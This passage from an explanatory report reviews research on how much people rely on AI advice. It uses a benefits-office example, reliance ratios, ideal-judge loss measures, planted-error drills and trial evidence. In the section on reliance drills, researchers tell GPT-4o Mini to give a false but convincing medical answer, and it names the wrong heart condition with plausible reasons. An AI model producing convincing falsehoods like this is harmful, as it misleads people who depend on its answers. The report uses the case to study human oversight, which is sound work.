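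Schemmer and colleagues summarise the outcomes in two ratios:

relative AI reliance = right advice adopted / all right advice that contradicts the person = 70/140 = 50%

relative self-reliance = wrong advice rejected / all wrong advice that contradicts the person = 40/60 = 67%

Each ratio is misleading on its own. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples scored higher on the first ratio, but lower on the second, than people who saw explanations based on features of the case. A researcher who reported only the first ratio would have recommended explanations with examples.

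With three or more possible answers, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. If the officer had to choose between paying in full, paying in part and refusing, some cases would fit none of the four outcomes.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis find that researchers use three views of what makes reliance appropriate. The views label the same behaviour differently, so an overreliance rate means little without its definition. To compare them, suppose that the officer and the AI are both right in 760 of the 800 cases where they agree, and both wrong in the other 40. Suppose also that the officer never changes an answer the AI agrees with.

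Ten of the 22 studies take what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, for which they cite *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022). On this view, a person overrelies when both the AI and the person's final answer are wrong, and underrelies when the AI is right but the final answer is wrong. The person's first answer doesn't matter, so the 40 shared mistakes count as overreliance even though the officer made them before he saw any advice.

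Another ten studies take the "appropriateness" view, which uses the two ratios above and ignores cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. The last two take the "dominance" view, which measures whether the AI's influence helps or harms. The advice corrected 70 of the officer's answers and turned 20 right answers wrong, a net gain of 50 correct answers. This view calls the 70 corrections "beneficial over-reliance", although elsewhere overreliance is always a mistake.

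Raees and Papangelis add another complication in an appendix, where their formulas for overreliance and underreliance both divide by the total number of disagreements. The same officer then gets three very different pairs of rates:

| Cases in the denominator | Overreliance | Underreliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All wrong advice, or all right advice | 60 of 100 (60%) | 70 of 900 (8%) |
| Only advice that contradicts the officer | 20 of 60 (33%) | 70 of 140 (50%) |
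| All disagreements | 20 of 200 (10%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |

A vendor could truthfully report an overreliance rate of 10%, and a critic 60%. The middle row is the most useful for judging how the officer responds to advice, but it leaves out the 40 shared mistakes. The office should count these too, because they harm claimants just as much and may be harder to catch. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisers, cites evidence that people look less closely at the AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion.

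Raees and Papangelis classify the participants in 20 of the 22 studies as novices, with no professional experience of the task. Most were recruited through online platforms, and seven studies only simulated the AI. An experienced officer knows more about claims than an online volunteer and has more to lose from a mistake. The office can copy the experiment, but it would be unwise to assume its staff will have the same rates.

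### Comparing the officer with an ideal judge

The officer accepted 20 pieces of wrong advice, so perhaps he should follow the AI less, but he also rejected 70 pieces of right advice, so perhaps he should follow it more. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) resolves this conflict by comparing a person with an ideal judge. This judge sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right on such a case, and picks the one with the better expected result.

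They define the reliance level as the chance that someone chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own answer)

The officer's reliance level is 90/200, or 45%. To find the ideal level, suppose the disagreements fall into three kinds that the judge can tell apart:

| What the claim depends on | Disagreements | AI right | Officer right |
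| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank statements | 90 | 85 | 5 |
| Rent and household details | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Handwritten doctors' letters | 50 | 10 | 40 |

The ideal judge follows the AI on the first two kinds of case and the officer on the third. The judge therefore follows the AI in 150 of the 200 cases, or 75%, and gets 85 + 45 + 40 = 170 right. The officer's rate of following the AI is 45%, so he underrelies on it by Guo and colleagues' definition.

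The officer does so even though he accepts a third of the wrong advice. The ideal judge accepts the same amount, 5 + 15 = 20 cases out of 60, because nothing distinguishes those cases from the many similar ones where the AI is right. But the ideal judge rejects only 10 pieces of right advice, while the officer rejects 70.

Guo and colleagues then measure how much each kind of mistake costs. Let y be the correct answer, yᵃ the answer from source a (the person or the AI), S the score for an answer, and v everything the judge can see. Two quantities describe what is achievable:

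rational baseline: R₀ = maxₐ E[S(yᵃ, y)]

rational benchmark: R = E[maxₐ E[S(yᵃ, y) | v]]

The baseline, R₀, is the number of correct cases from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is higher, here 140. The benchmark, R, is the number the ideal judge gets right, here 170. The difference, Δ = R − R₀ = 30, is the most correct cases that anyone could add to the baseline by choosing between the two answers case by case.

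A third quantity, Rᵐ, is the score of an ideal judge who must follow the AI exactly as often as the officer does. With only 90 cases to give to the AI, this judge picks those where its advantage is greatest, the bank statements, and gets 85 + 15 + 40 = 140 right. If B is the officer's actual score of 110, the two losses are

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/Δ = (170 − 140)/30 = 1.0

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/Δ = (140 − 110)/30 = 1.0

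The reliance loss comes from following the AI too rarely. The discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases; the term does not refer to unequal treatment of claimants. Each loss means 30 fewer correct decisions. The losses add up to more than 1 because the officer achieves none of the possible gain and also does worse than the AI alone.

The officer has some ability to tell good advice from bad. He made 110 correct decisions, whereas following the AI in 90 randomly chosen disagreements would have given him about 96 on average. He could make 30 more correct decisions either by always following the AI or by following it as often as he does now but only on bank statements.

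The ideal level of reliance also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so an office can't tell whether its staff rely on the AI too much or too little until it has decided that. Suppose that in every disagreement the AI says "refuse" and the officer says "pay", and that a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful payment. On rent and household details, following the AI would cause 15 wrongful refusals, which are as bad as 60 wrongful payments, while following the officer would cause 45 wrongful payments. The ideal judge would therefore follow the AI only on bank statements, in 90 cases out of 200. The officer's rate of 45% would then match the ideal, and his entire loss would come from following the AI in the wrong cases.

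Separating the losses can also change how researchers interpret an experiment. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers suspected that overreliance had kept explanations from improving the results. People followed the AI somewhat too often, but this hurt their results much less than following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal judge would have gained little from their answers, so no training or explanation could have made them much better than the AI alone.

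The method's weak point is that researchers have to estimate the ideal judge's score. If they treat every file as unique and use hindsight, the judge gets all 200 disagreements right. The officer's losses then become 0.83 and 0.67, although his behaviour hasn't changed. Sorting files into a few broad kinds avoids this, but may ignore clues that a careful person could use. Guo and colleagues calculated their results both ways and reached the same conclusions. Their definition also covers only a choice between two answers, so it does not fit an officer who has £70 a week in mind, sees an AI estimate of £90 and settles on £80.

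### When advice is usually right, errors are rare or staff have no view

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a hypothetical person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and follows the AI, which turns out to be wrong. This is overreliance if judged by the outcome, but it was the right choice given what the person could have known. Fok and Weld prefer the second standard, which they call "strategy-graded", because under the first the same choice can count as both right and wrong. For example, a lender may follow the same AI advice on two identical loan applications, and one borrower may repay while the other defaults.

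They are right about how to judge the person, because an office that punished staff every time they accepted wrong advice would teach them to reject good advice too. But the office still needs to count outcomes. A claimant who wrongly loses her benefits needs them back even if the officer acted sensibly, and repeated bad results from sensible decisions are a reason to improve the tool.

Good reliance doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Fok and Weld describe two people using an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both always recognise when it is right, and otherwise answer for themselves. Alone, the first person is right 80% of the time and the second 50%. They rely on the AI equally well, but the first gets 82% of the answers right and the second 55%.

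Rare errors make the rates extreme and unreliable. Suppose the AI improves until it is right in 198 of the 200 disagreements. An officer who always follows it accepts 100% of the wrong advice that contradicts him, but makes only two mistakes in these cases. If the ideal judge could spot one of those two, the possible gain is a single case, and missing it gives the officer a reliance loss of 1.0. The first officer's reliance loss was also 1.0, but it represented 30 lost correct decisions. If the judge could spot neither mistake, Δ is zero and the losses are undefined. The office should therefore report the number and seriousness of the cases alongside these ratios. At 1,000 claims a week, it would also need 15 weeks to collect 30 cases in which the AI was wrong and the officer's first answer was right.

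All these definitions are hard to apply when staff never form a view of their own. Guo and colleagues assume that people make their own prediction and also consult the AI. An officer who reads the recommendation first and approves it has no earlier answer to compare with his final one, so the office cannot measure his reliance level. He would get 900 of the 1,000 claims right by copying the AI, compared with 870 for the officer in the example. His results alone would give the office no reason to worry, but they would not show whether he could catch a mistake.

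The same problem affects the summarising tool. A caseworker who reads only the summary depends on the AI even if she thinks hard and reaches her own decision. The tool makes no recommendation, so if the summary leaves out a doctor's letter, she has nothing to disagree with. The office could have her decide some claims from the full file before showing her the summary, but this would measure a different way of working from her usual one.

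### What an organisation can learn from its logs

Most software can record the AI's answer and the final decision. An office that wants more than a rate of agreement has to collect more:

| Measure | What the office needs |
| --- | --- |
| How often final decisions match the AI's | The AI's answers and the final decisions |
| Reliance level | Also the officer's own answer, saved before he sees the advice |
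| Share of right and wrong advice accepted | Also the correct answers |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | Also the cost of each kind of mistake, and enough similar cases to estimate the ideal judge's score |
| How often staff catch rare errors | Planted errors |
| Whether advice improves decisions | A control group that decides without it |

In the example, the final decisions match the AI's in 800 + 90 = 890 cases out of 1,000. When the AI's answer differs from the officer's, he rejects it more often than he accepts it, but an auditor who saw only the 89% might well conclude that he approves whatever the AI recommends. A high rate of agreement may simply mean that most claims are easy.

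Saving the officer's first answer solves this problem, but asking for it may change his behaviour. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, in which some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's advice. Those participants had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss than participants who saw the advice immediately. The office could ask for a first answer on a random tenth of claims and check whether final decisions on those claims differ from decisions on the rest.

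To learn which answers were correct, the office can have experienced staff regrade the disagreements blind, as in a local test. Appeals miss too many mistakes to replace blind regrading. In other fields, even regrading can't show which answers were correct. For example, a lender never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

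Even with correct answers, the results from one officer are imprecise. He accepted 20 out of 60 pieces of wrong advice, which is compatible with a long-run rate from 23% to 46%. The office can pool results from several officers to estimate the average more precisely, but it shouldn't use 1,000 claims to rank them.

Chatbot logs are harder to interpret because users don't click a button to accept or reject advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed students' conversations with ChatGPT in a field study. In such conversations, a student may thank the chatbot for an answer and then ignore it. To measure reliance on a chatbot, an organisation would have to compare the conversation with the work the person handed in.

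Logs can also record whether a caseworker opened the file and for how long, but a caseworker can open a file and still miss the mistake in it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI agents, found a gap between how confident people were, how much they visibly checked and whether they detected defects.

Some AI advice concerns questions with no correct answer, such as whether to phone or write to a claimant. The office can still count how often staff change their minds after seeing the advice, but it cannot determine how often they should have.

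### Planting errors

If real errors are too rare to study, an organisation can create some. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose secretly putting mistakes into AI output and checking whether staff reject them. They compare these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their employees. An investigator can edit the output by hand or tell the AI to mislead. When the researchers told GPT-4o Mini, a 2024 model, to give a false but convincing answer to a medical question, it named the wrong heart condition and gave reasons why the symptoms matched it.

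The mistakes must be serious enough to matter, but not so obvious that everyone catches them. The person must also be able to do better without the AI, because Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following advice on a problem one would solve more effectively alone. In the benefits office, an investigator could remove a decisive doctor's letter from a summary but leave it in the file. A caseworker who reads the whole file should find it.

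A drill must not harm anyone. In Hunter and colleagues' example, doctors use AI to draft emails to patients. About one draft in a thousand contains a planted mistake, and the software stops the doctor from sending that draft. Doctors can suspend the drills if something urgent comes up. For work such as nuclear command, where misleading an operator is never safe, the drills belong in a separate training environment. The benefits office would need software that blocks the decision and restores the correct summary, and it should exclude claims from the drills if a delay could lead to someone losing their home.

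Planted errors alone reveal only half of what the office needs to know, because a caseworker who rejects everything will pass every drill. Peh and colleagues recommend also counting how often people change output that was correct, and combining the two rates into a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of errors a person catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items they wrongly change. The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of zero means the person can't tell errors from correct output. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% would make d′ infinite, so Peh and colleagues add half a case to each count and one to each total.

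Suppose two caseworkers each review 10 summaries with planted errors and 40 correct ones. The first catches 9 errors but also rejects 20 correct summaries, for a d′ of about 1.1. The second catches 7 errors and rejects only 2 correct summaries, for a d′ of about 2.0. The second is better at telling good summaries from bad, although the first is more suspicious. With only 10 errors each, the difference in d′ could be due to chance.

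Drills also change the behaviour they measure. Several participants in *Looks Fine to Me* said they checked more carefully after noticing or learning of a failure, and one suspected a trap in the questions. The first drill is therefore probably the best guide to ordinary work, as long as nobody expects it. Results also depend on how common the errors are. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites research in which people got worse at detecting a signal the rarer it was and the longer they watched. A caseworker who catches 7 errors in a batch of 50 summaries might catch a smaller share if they were spread over a year. Planting one error per 1,000 claims would be more realistic, but would give the office only one test a week across all its staff.

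Hunter and colleagues also worry that people may start rejecting good advice after a drill. They propose an experiment in which at least 150 medical students, split into three groups, would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills followed by feedback. If the drills made students reject too much good advice, the group given drills could do worse overall than the group that used AI without them.

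### Using a control group

The office can test the recommendations as it would test its summaries, by withholding them on randomly chosen claims. Those claims form a control group, which is particularly useful when staff have no first answer to record. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes a version in which a person still makes every decision, so an organisation can use it even where the law forbids leaving decisions to software. The paper also shows how to analyse the results when the truth is known for only some decisions.

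If the benefits office did this with officers like the one in the example, the officers would get about 82% of claims right without advice and 87% with it. The advice helps, but we can't tell from these two figures whether the officers rely on it well. The gain of 5 percentage points comes from adopting 70 pieces of right advice and 20 pieces of wrong advice per 1,000 claims. Officers who adopted 50 pieces of right advice and no wrong advice would have the same gain.

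The office can also run the AI on the control group's claims without showing officers its answers. The office can then see how often officers working alone disagree with the AI, and regrading those claims shows who was right. In the example, the AI alone would get 90% right, so the office would learn that its officers lose 3 percentage points of accuracy by not always following the tool. It would still have to save officers' first answers on some claims to find out which advice they reject.

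## Whether people rely on AI too much or too little

People accept a lot of wrong AI advice and reject a lot of correct AI advice, often in the same experiment. Which mistake does more harm depends on how accurate the AI is and how its output is presented. A caseworker who reads only an AI summary will probably rely on it too much, while a claims officer who decides before seeing the AI's recommendation will more often ignore it when he shouldn't.

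### Following wrong advice

Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. People who thought well of AI also corrected fewer mistakes, but the experiment could not assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between these people could be the cause. The effect of effort is a concern for the benefits office, where a caseworker can accept a summary in a second but may need ten minutes to find a missing doctor's letter.

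Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online platform to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4, a 2023 model, gave correct advice on 16 of every 20 questions. The table shows how often participants answered wrongly.

| What participants saw | Tutors | Online participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions the AI got wrong: no advice | 52% | 54% |
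| Questions the AI got wrong: its verdict only | 66% | 76% |
| Questions the AI got wrong: its verdict and written reasoning | 75% | 80% |
| Questions the AI got right: no advice | 25% | 22% |
| Questions the AI got right: its verdict only | 21% | 13% |
| Questions the AI got right: its verdict and written reasoning | 16% | 12% |

Chen and colleagues count every wrong answer that follows wrong advice as overreliance, which gives a rate of 66% for tutors who saw only the verdict. But tutors got 52% of these questions wrong without any advice, so the advice probably added about 14 percentage points to their error rate. For the online participants, it probably added about 22 points.

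The advice also prevented mistakes on the questions the AI got right, which were four times as common as the ones it got wrong. Seeing the verdict raised the online participants' overall accuracy from 71% to 74%, while the tutors' stayed at about 70%. Anyone who had copied the AI every time would have scored 80%. So even here, where wrong advice clearly caused mistakes, people also lost a lot of accuracy by rejecting correct advice.

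In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could make up for the weaknesses of GPT-5-mini. They picked the questions on which the model was least confident and showed online participants its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On the 122 questions they analysed, participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, the rise was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

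Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, and some of their observations fit. On tedious tasks, participants used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it, and they tended to settle on the model's first answer even when its second was right. But their accuracy did not fall where the model was wrong. The model's help did not make them better at catching its mistakes, which is less serious than making them worse. There were also few mistakes they could have caught, since the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the larger set of 952 questions.

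### Doctors who see wrong advice

In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians working from written cases also made less accurate diagnoses when an AI gave them systematically biased recommendations. Visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper that proposes a test of AI second opinions in medicine, summarises the study.

This harm can be rare if the AI is seldom wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists worked both with and without an AI system. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 diagnoses. Using a strict definition, the researchers judged that adopting the AI's error had harmed the pathologist's diagnosis in 12 of those 120 cases, or 10%. This rate isn't comparable with the tutors' 66%, which includes mistakes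 they would have made anyway.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, looked at what makes wrong advice convincing. They built CORA, an assistant that looks up medical texts and cites them in its answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 exam questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, and rated whether each source supported the answer. After that, they could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

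The following figures cover the 219 cases where either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| | A source seemed to support CORA's answer | No source seemed to support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer about two-thirds of the time. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which answers seemed well supported. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it in the source.

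Despite the paper's title, the physicians made more mistakes by rejecting CORA's correct advice (61 cases) than by accepting its wrong advice (17 cases). They ended up right in 141 of the 219 cases, but would have been right in 171 if they had always accepted CORA's answer. Even where no source seemed to support CORA, it was right in 50 of 75 cases. An ideal judge who was no better than the physicians at telling good answers from bad would have followed CORA more often.

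Trials of doctors with general chatbots fit this pattern. *AI Consilium* describes one in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but again not clearly better than the AI alone. These results could arise because doctors rely on the AI too little, or because they leave important facts out of their questions to the chatbot.

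### Rejecting right advice

The broadest evidence that people rely on AI too little comes from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed ten datasets containing 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting growths during colonoscopies, recognising faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. All the questions had two possible answers, and the AI was right 77% of the time on average.

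When the AI contradicted people and was right, they accepted its answer in only 34% of cases. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they kept their own answer in 80% of cases. They mostly stuck to what they already thought, so they avoided most of the bad advice but also missed most of the good advice.

People lost more by rejecting the AI's right advice than they gained by rejecting its wrong advice, because the AI was right more often than they were. In 1,000 typical cases, the AI would be right and the person wrong in about 210, and the reverse would be true in about 130. People would accept right advice in 71 of the 210 and reject wrong advice in 104 of the 130, so they would be right in 175 of these 340 cases. If they always accepted the AI's answer, they would be right in 210.

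The results behind these averages vary widely by task, and the AI systems are old. One was a simple statistical model, trained on hotel reviews by 2019. A person might reasonably be slower to accept a verdict from such a program than an argument from a current language model. But the systems' age doesn't fully explain the result, because the people who used CORA in 2026 also rejected too much correct advice.

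### Poor discernment and too much caution

Berger and colleagues separate two possible reasons why people gain so little from advice. People may be unable to tell right advice from wrong, or they may be too reluctant to accept any of it. If people never change an answer the AI agrees with, and people and AI make their mistakes independently, the accuracy of a person with advice is

pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

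Here p is the person's accuracy without the AI, and q is the AI's accuracy. H is the share of right opposing advice that the person accepts, and F is the share of wrong opposing advice that they accept. The three terms cover the cases where both are right, where only the person is right and they ignore the AI, and where only the AI is right and the person accepts its answer.

The sensitivity measure d′ works for advice as it does for planted errors, with H as the hit rate and F as the false-alarm rate. Signal detection theory also provides a measure of caution:

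c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

A positive c means that people tend to reject advice, and a negative c that they tend to accept it, whatever its quality.

The averages above (H = 34% and F = 20%) give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and too cautious about accepting it. Suppose they had been no better at telling the two apart, but as inclined to accept advice as they actually were to reject it. They would have accepted 80% of the right advice and 66% of the wrong advice. They would have been right in 212 of the 340 cases instead of 175, even though they would have accepted wrong advice more than three times as often.

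Getting better at telling right advice from wrong would help more, if people could learn to do it. With the same caution but a d′ of 1.5, they would accept 55% of the right advice and only 8% of the wrong advice, and they would be right in about 234 cases.

The main problem differs from task to task. When the task was to detect fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people were right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. People could have done much better just by accepting the AI's advice more often. When the task was to judge whether book reviews were positive or negative, people were right 88% of the time alone and the AI was right 84% of the time. People showed little bias for or against its advice, and accepting more of it would not have helped them unless they also got much better at telling when the AI was right.

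### Letting a second person break ties

Berger and colleagues propose an arrangement that doesn't require anyone to judge advice. A person and the AI assess each case separately. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people advice. The gain averaged 4.45 percentage points and ranged from 0.2 to 6.6.

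The gain comes from accepting more of the AI's right answers. When the first person and the AI disagreed and the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people accepted such advice. But when the AI was wrong, the second person sided against it only 47% of the time, whereas people rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. Cases that an AI gets wrong often mislead people as well, so a second person is a weaker safeguard than one might expect.

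In the 1,000 typical cases, the second person would get 149 of the 210 and 61 of the 130 right, for a total of 210, the same as always accepting the AI's answer. On average, the arrangement makes up for people's reluctance to accept advice but adds little to the AI's own accuracy, although it beat the AI alone in some datasets. An organisation might still prefer it to full automation, because the law may require a person to make the decision or somebody has to be accountable for it.

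The results depend heavily on who breaks the ties. Berger and colleagues divided people into three groups by how well they did alone. Compared with getting advice, the arrangement gained the weakest group 8 percentage points and the strongest 1.9. But when the tie-breaker came from the weakest group, everyone did worse than with advice. They suggest giving the role to senior staff, who would then see only the disputed cases.

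The arrangement needed a tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. If the benefits office handled 1,000 claims a week, officers disagreed with the AI on 200 of them, and each claim took 15 minutes to decide, the tie-breaks would take 50 hours a week. Officers would also have to start deciding claims without first seeing the AI's recommendation. Nobody would recheck claims where the first officer and the AI made the same mistake.

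The researchers simulated this arrangement by combining answers that people had already given without AI, so the "tie-breakers" did not know there was a disagreement. Real tie-breakers would know, and might look more carefully, or might guess that the disagreement was with the AI and let that influence their decision. An office should test the arrangement on old claims first.

### Cadets and quiz players

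*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer.

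In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences in background and skill. The two groups "rejected" correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of all trials.

Those last two figures probably overstate underreliance. Judging by the number of trials, Kahn and colleagues seem to have included those where the advice matched the participant's first answer. If so, a cadet who gave the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed was counted as rejecting correct advice.

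Their results don't suggest that people were reacting to the algorithm itself, although they call this behaviour algorithm aversion. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of trials with AI advice and 6.1% with advice from a human analyst. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Cadets did respond to information about the adviser's quality. They switched in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. The public switched about as often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%).

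The cadets' training with AI may explain why they followed wrong advice less often than the public, but other explanations are possible. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were much better at the task in the practice rounds (77% right, compared with 52%).

Some people make few mistakes of either kind. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players. Each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. Someone who had always known which of the two systems to pick would have scored 78%. Teams failed to adopt a right suggestion in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7%.

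One reason may be that quiz players often know when they don't know the answer. In about half the cases, the teams had no answer or little confidence in theirs, and in those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. The right answer to a quiz question is also often easy to recognise once somebody suggests it. A doctor who thinks a mole is harmless has neither advantage when a program disagrees.

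The players did much worse when an AI system gave the same wrong answer as they did. When one system repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right answer, teams failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of cases. Buying a second AI tool may therefore not protect an office from its caseworkers' errors, because a caseworker can treat an answer that matches her own as confirmation.

Players could also silence an AI teammate in rounds where it could answer without asking them. In 73% of these decisions they silenced it too late, after it had already lost them points. In 18% they silenced it too early, on average by about ten questions in a round of twenty. The same teams therefore relied on AI both too much and too little within one evening. But they learned from seeing the results. When the two systems disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by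 the end.

### What pushes people one way or the other

How much people rely on AI seems to depend a lot on whether they answer before seeing its advice. The physicians who used CORA, the cadets and the quiz players all answered first, and most of them either kept their answer too often or wrongly kept it nearly as often as they wrongly gave it up. The tutors saw the AI's verdict together with the question, and wrong verdicts did them more harm. These experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, cite research in which people relied on AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view, and more appropriately when they formed a view first.

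Part of the difference may also come from counting shared mistakes as overreliance, which inflated the tutors' rate. Researchers can exclude those mistakes only if people answer before seeing the AI's answer.

Fluent text makes people more likely to follow an AI's advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. In the tutoring experiment, written reasoning raised tutors' error rate after wrong advice from 66% to 75% and lowered it after right advice from 21% to 16%. Highlighting the relevant words in the student feedback had no significant effect on either rate. Tutors took 10 seconds per question with written reasoning and 6 seconds with the verdict alone, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. A language model's advice usually comes as fluent text, so experiments that show people only a verdict may understate how readily they follow it.

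Difficult tasks and heavy workloads can lead people to rely on AI too much or too little. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people depend on AI more when they have to weigh more facts, and that they consult its explanations most in borderline cases. But overloaded people sometimes stop using a complicated system altogether. Only one of the studies they reviewed reported how many variables participants had to consider, so it is hard to say how much difficulty affects reliance. At the benefits office, a caseworker with 60 claims a day will probably choose whichever option saves work. If accepting the summary closes a claim, she will probably accept it. If using the tool means writing instructions and waiting for an answer, she may ignore it.

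High stakes might make people more careful, but the evidence is weak. According to *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how users perceive AI diagnoses, physicians are unlikely to adopt a language model's conclusions in high-risk cases unless it justifies them transparently. That describes the physicians' attitudes more than their behaviour. Being cautious about a system can also mean rejecting its output when it is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification and shot the aircraft down.

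### Whether experts resist wrong advice better

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the automation bias in experiments comes from participants who have little reason to care. They count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all gave experts a task from their own work. Of the studies that found it, five gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and two gave people such as medical students tasks unlike their usual ones. Three tested experts on their own kind of work and found weaker evidence of bias.

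The idea is plausible, since online workers earn more by finishing quickly and doctors have patients to think about, but the count is weak evidence for it. The list of nine includes one study twice, and its groups add up to ten. Ziadeh and Knoche also sorted the studies after they knew the results, so the pattern could be due to chance.

The tutors followed wrong advice less often than the online participants did, but this isn't good evidence for the claim, because they also followed right advice less often. When they saw only the AI's verdict, tutors agreed with 79% of right verdicts and 66% of wrong ones, while online participants agreed with 87% and 76%. Both groups had a d′ of about 0.4, so the tutors were less willing to take advice but no better at telling good advice from bad. Without AI, they also did no better than the online participants, so their experience may not have helped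 much with this task.

Other results are similar. Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between strong and weak performers in how well they used advice. In the quiz tournaments, some strong teams relied on AI too little and some weak teams too much, while middling teams came closest to the right amount. The dermatology physicians were working in their own field, although on exam questions, and still switched from a right answer to CORA's wrong one in 17 of 48 cases.

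Experts probably accept less wrong advice from AI than other people do, but at least partly because they accept less advice overall. An office with experienced caseworkers will therefore get less out of a good tool, although it is better protected against a bad one.

### Evidence from courts and clinics

Participants in an experiment know they are being studied, and their mistakes don't send anyone to jail. Judges in the United States have used risk scores for years to help decide whom to release before trial or send to prison. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews what happened. Most of these scores come from simple formulas based on facts such as age and criminal record, so they have little in common with language models except that a person receives the advice and makes the decision.

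In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges saw a score from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in some cases but not in others. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations made decisions that matched them 70% of the time, but they were no better or worse than judges without the tool at telling who would reoffend. This held for men and women and across racial groups.

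As at the benefits office, neither the rate of agreement nor the overall result shows how far the judges relied on the tool. The null result also doesn't mean that judges should have followed the tool more. Overriding it can be good judgement, since one analysis of the trial found that its recommendations were wrong more often than the decisions of judges working alone, and too harsh on defendants who would not have reoffended.

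A review of 22 observational studies found slightly less imprisonment and reoffending where courts used risk scores, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the scores have had modest effects at most, and that judges show no sign of treating them as a shortcut.

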